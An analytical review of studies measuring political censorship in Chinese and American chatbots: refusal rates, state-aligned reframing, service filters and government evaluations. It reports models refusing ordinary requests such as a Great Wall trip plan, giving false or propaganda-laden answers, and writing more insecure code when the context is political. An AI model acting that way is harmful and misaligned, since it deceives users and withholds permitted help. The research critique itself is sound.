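The five non-China models come from only two families, GPT and Llama, so the comparison is weaker than the 14,500 answers per model might suggest. If origin made no difference, the chance that the four China models would have the four highest refusal rates out of nine is 1 in 126, treating the three OpenAI models and two versions of Llama2 as independent. Counting each family once leaves four Chinese developers and two American ones, which raises the chance to 1 in 15. The sizes of the gaps make coincidence less plausible than the ranking alone does, but asking more questions would not make up for the small number of developers.

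The two families may also be unusually permissive. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the OpenAI and Meta models refused between 220 and 726 times in Simplified Chinese, and the Google and Anthropic models between 905 and 2,665 times. Some of those refusals concerned sexual keywords, which are not on Pan and Xu's list. Still, including Gemini or Claude in Pan and Xu's study would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. Even 2,665 refusals is at most 23% of the sensitive questions, well below the rates for BaiChuan, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot.

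American models can also be cautious about China specifically. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten mostly American models on requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. On average they refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about permissive ones, but the models differed widely. According to Osmonbekov, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material about any country. The Board could not determine the cause. Chinese regulation of the developer cannot explain Claude's refusals, so some refusals about China must have another cause.

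Liu and colleagues tried to separate political restriction from general caution. They matched 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as manipulating an election, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. For each set, they subtracted the American models' refusal rate from that of the Chinese-developed models. The difference was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, which suggests that the extra caution of the Chinese models is mainly political.

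The evidence for that is weak. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models as Chinese, and about 17 of them produce a result at least as large (p = 0.243). When Liu and colleagues dropped GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, the figure fell to −0.9, so such comparisons can depend heavily on a couple of models. This is less damaging to Pan and Xu than it looks, because they asked for basic facts, whereas many developers would want any model to refuse to help rig an election.

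Liu and colleagues' experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model's responses to the same requests set in different places. The Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of requests for political help set in China, compared with 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same in each place.

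The Chinese models' difference of 62 points is about 39 points larger than the American models' difference, 22.9% against none. If the American difference roughly measures how cautious models are about China without Chinese regulation, that caution doesn't explain the other 39 points. Compliance could explain them, but so could Chinese training data, which could teach a model that organising a petition in Beijing is risky. The 39-point figure applies only to requests in English.

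The models are probably not just confused about what is dangerous. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese-developed models to classify the same requests instead of fulfilling them, three did so without refusing, and they correctly recognised 95.2% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. In the main experiment, the four models had refused 42% of such requests, and they often refused requests for mobilisation too. Liu and colleagues consider three remaining causes: companies being cautious under vague rules, a side effect of ordinary safety training, and the training data. They say that their experiments cannot distinguish between these.

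### What would separate the explanations

The most useful test would compare a model before and after its developer trained it to comply. Some Chinese companies publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the finished chatbot. If the base model can supply the facts about Liu Xiaobo and the chatbot refuses, the training data did not cause the refusal. If the base model already calls him a Japanese scientist, later training did not cause the error. Researchers would have to run both versions on their own machines to exclude any filter in the company's service. They would also need to phrase the questions as text to complete, because a base model is not trained for conversation.

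Researchers could also vary the data by training two small models on Chinese text, one with state media and one without, then giving both the same ordinary post-training and counting refusals and favourable answers. An easier improvement would be to redesign the question list so that sensitive and harmless subjects had similar amounts of coverage in Chinese text, for example by pairing an obscure protest with an equally obscure flood. A model short of information should fail on both, while a censored one should fail mainly on the protest.

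None of this would distinguish a company that obeys the law from one that avoids politics for commercial reasons, because both would add refusals after the initial training. Researchers would need to compare models from the same company that are under different legal obligations. The Interim Measures exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in mainland China, so researchers could compare a company's domestic version with one it sells only abroad. If both had the same training data and only the domestic version refused, legal compliance would be by far the most likely reason, provided that customers in the two markets wanted similar things.

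## Reception and the debate over influence outside China

Desmarais (2026) covered the study for Euronews three days after it appeared, in *China’s AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*. The headline presents censorship as an established finding, but in the article Desmarais writes that the chatbots "may be censored" and reports Pan and Xu's caution that state pressure does not explain every difference.

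Some details in Desmarais's article go beyond the paper. Desmarais writes in the opening sentence that Chinese chatbots often echo official narratives, but Pan and Xu only gave examples of this and did not measure how often it happened. Desmarais also writes that "the chatbots" failed to mention the Great Firewall, when the paper quotes a single model. Desmarais repeats the paper's wrong name for the CAC and quotes no Chinese official or developer.

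CEIAS made a more serious mistake when it reported that the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Western models. The Chinese range leaves out ChatGLM, which refused 10% of the time, and so makes the gap look much wider than it was. CEIAS also describes all 145 questions as politically sensitive, although 30 of them are the less-sensitive questions.

Researchers have also overstated the paper's findings. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that Pan and Xu attributed the gap to regulatory compulsion, but they omit Pan and Xu's warning that the study does not establish a cause.

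In WIRED's article of 26 February, Pan said that censorship works best when it is hard to detect, and that papers like this one become outdated quickly. Both remarks raise problems for the study, because its clearest result is a count of refusals, which are fairly easy to notice, and three of its four Chinese models date from 2023.

### Refusals and official framing

Yang and colleagues measured refusals and state-aligned framing separately. They tested nine open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the models. All nine accept images as well as text. Seven are Chinese, and the other two are Mistral's Pixtral and a version of Meta's Llama. In the main test, the researchers asked the models to describe 200 pictures of politically sensitive subjects, in Chinese and in English. This test and some smaller ones produced 21,708 responses.

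Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's official account. One response described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade" that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". The researchers also tried a rule that looks for refusal phrases, which can't detect an answer like this. The rule caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers.

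Four of the models are successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The lengths below are medians that exclude refusals and formatting.

| Model | Released | Refused (%) | State-aligned framing (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

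Yang and colleagues conclude that censorship has moved from refusals, which users can see, to fluent reframing, which they may not notice. State-aligned framing rose by 28 percentage points, but the oldest model refused only 9% of the time. Even if every refusal had turned into a state-aligned answer, most of the increase must have come from questions the oldest model had answered without such framing.

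There are other possible reasons for the increase. The models grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the last one has a different architecture. The two newest also write about four times as much as the oldest. An answer counts as state-aligned if any part of it promotes the official account, even if it also contains accurate facts, so a longer answer has more chances to qualify. Newer models may also recognise more of the pictures, and a model can't reframe a picture of a detention camp it doesn't recognise. Four models are also too few to establish a trend statistically. Even a perfectly steady rise gives p = 0.083, because 2 of the 24 possible orderings are perfectly steady, one upwards and one downwards.

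The measure of framing is rough. Three human experts labelled 200 responses and agreed only modestly about framing, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judges detected fewer than half of the cases that a majority of the experts identified, so the reported rates are probably too low. The size of the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models also depended on the judge: Claude detected framing 3.2 times as often in the Chinese models, and GPT-5.5 detected it 1.6 times as often. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was not statistically significant at the level of whole models.

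In Yang and colleagues' study, the language of the prompt mattered about as much for official framing as the origin of the model. Framing appeared in 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of responses to English ones, and in 12.9% of responses from Chinese models and 4.0% of those from other models. In Pan and Xu's refusal data, language mattered much less than origin. Training data may therefore have more to do with official framing than with refusals, which would fit what Waight and colleagues found when they retrained Llama on state media. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their language comparison cannot rule out training data as a cause. Their study is not entirely independent of Pan and Xu's, since they credit Pan's research with inspiring it and thank her for feedback on a draft.

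Refusals have not disappeared, though. In one of their smaller tests, Yang and colleagues named a subject in text and asked nine models to introduce it, a method very close to Pan and Xu's. The models refused 25.0% of the time and gave state-aligned answers 36.5% of the time. For text questions, counting refusals therefore still detects much of the problem but misses the larger part.

Tests of newer models by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, support the same conclusion. The company asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but often endorsed official positions instead.

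Some of them also criticised the government openly. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and wrote that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers had documented the violations extensively. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results, in which even the Qwen model that used official framing most often left it out of two-thirds of its answers. The developer of GLM-5.3 Flash, Zhipu, also made ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models in the original study.

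Vals AI counts an answer as pro-China if it portrays the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so an accurate answer about something the government did well could raise a model's score.

### Restrictions in the service and in the model

A company can build restrictions into the service around a model or into the model's weights. A foreign company that downloads the weights and runs the model itself avoids the restrictions in the service but keeps any that the developer trained into the weights.

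In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied blocking in the web versions of five chatbots in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, 240 in all, and asked each version five times. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14.

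The services can block a question before the model sees it, after a web search, or while the model is writing its answer. Blocks on questions were very consistent, but only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered a block on the answer did so in all five attempts. This is probably because the model words its answer differently each time, and the filter reacts to the wording.

In one case, Qwen answered the question "Who is the leader of China?" by naming Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a content warning, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the censorship. People who use the apps may therefore encounter more censorship than Pan and Xu's refusal rates suggest.

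According to Ablove and colleagues, the open-weight versions of the models do not have these filters. The filters do apply to foreigners who use the Chinese companies' own websites. When the researchers repeated their tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, four of the services blocked the same questions in all three places, and Baidu's chatbot was similarly consistent.

DeepSeek-R1 also has restrictions in its weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the model censored its answers even when it ran outside DeepSeek's service, so the company's filters could not be the cause. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. This filtering makes general caution an unlikely explanation for R1's behaviour.

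Only 2.7% of the censored replies were explicit refusals, and the other 97.3% were stock statements of the official position. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. A search for refusals could therefore miss nearly all of the censored replies. The researchers selected these prompts because R1 censored them, so the percentages do not measure how often it censors political questions. In both kinds of censored reply, R1 skipped the written reasoning it normally produces before an answer, which suggests that its developer trained it to handle these subjects differently.

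### Products and users abroad

Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China could pass on censorship without knowing it if they build products on Chinese models. They mention concerns about GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists. In another example, DeepSeek declined to help a tourist plan a visit to the Great Wall at Mutianyu, possibly because rock inscriptions near the site praise Mao Zedong. The example shows how restrictions on political content could affect a travel app, but it is a single refusal with no confirmed cause.

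Pan and Xu expect the harm to fall mainly on people who know little about Chinese politics. Someone who already knows about Tiananmen may ask a chatbot about it only to test the system, but someone who asks out of curiosity may get an apology or a false answer and learn nothing. Pan and Xu argue that either kind of reply makes censorship harder to recognise than a blocked website does. Yang and colleagues instead regard a refusal as an honest signal, because the user at least learns to look for another source.

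Pan and Xu did not test any product built on a Chinese model, but later work gives their warning some support. Ozerov reports that some versions of Qwen retrained by other developers were less pro-China, though the original model's leaning could still reappear. Some models also inserted official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China while doing routine tasks. OpenAI's latest image model was among them, so avoiding Chinese models does not entirely remove the problem. However, Chinese models generally leaned less towards Beijing when told they were working for a company in the United States. Tests without such context may therefore exaggerate the leaning that customers of an American product would see.

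The effects can extend to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China replaced much of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Chinese. Qwen was the exception, at about 14% in both languages.

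CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used Claude to score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary whose providers may add their own instructions, so the results do not show whether the diversions come from the weights. A 2026 report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service inspired the test. According to CEIAS, the report found that DeepSeek hid key information and inserted Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonia's security, and it called this a threat.

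Censorship does not seem to have deterred many customers. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, observers expected censorship to make Chinese models less competitive. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other companies have since built models that compete globally. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, and many customers may want a model for programming and never ask it about politics.

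Politics may affect even programming. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding politically sensitive context, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50%.

### Restrictions in American models

Government speech restrictions could reach users abroad by routes other than Chinese developers. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) carried an Associated Press story about the Oversight Board's tests under a summary line stating that major models are "likely to refuse" to criticise restrictive leaders. This overstates the result, because the ten models refused an average of 34% of such requests. They were more than twice as likely to refuse these requests as requests to criticise leaders of permissive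 countries, and the story itself uses the more accurate wording "more likely".

DeepSeek's models did not stand out. R1 refused 4% of requests for critical flyers and poems about permissive countries and 30% of those about restrictive ones, and DeepSeek-V3 refused 7% and 35%. The figures were 0% and 30% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 1% and 30% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% and 59% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These results do not show that DeepSeek is as open about China as its American competitors, because the restrictive group combines China with Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the Oversight Board tested the models only in English, through American cloud services with their extra content filters turned off.

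The Oversight Board queried the models from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. It wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect what their models write, and to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has influenced an answer. Disclosure would help with deliberate restrictions, but less with bias from training data, which a company may not know about. The Board therefore also asks companies to look for such bias when they select data and test their models.

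### Government evaluations

The US government was testing Chinese models for official Chinese narratives before the study appeared, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates are less dramatic. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

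In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures are not comparable with those from September. The published results of its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro cover capability and cost but include no censorship score.

These evaluations are useful because they measure what a model asserts, which refusal counts do not. They are also part of an economic rivalry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the September release to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and NIST presented the work as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan. Nothing here suggests that Pan and Xu influenced US policy. The two evaluations that covered censorship came out before their paper, and the one published afterwards did not cover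 censorship.

American regulators are also considering political bias in AI more generally. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" when answering factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls that premise speculative and contrasts it with the Oversight Board's findings, which he considers evidence of a real, international problem.
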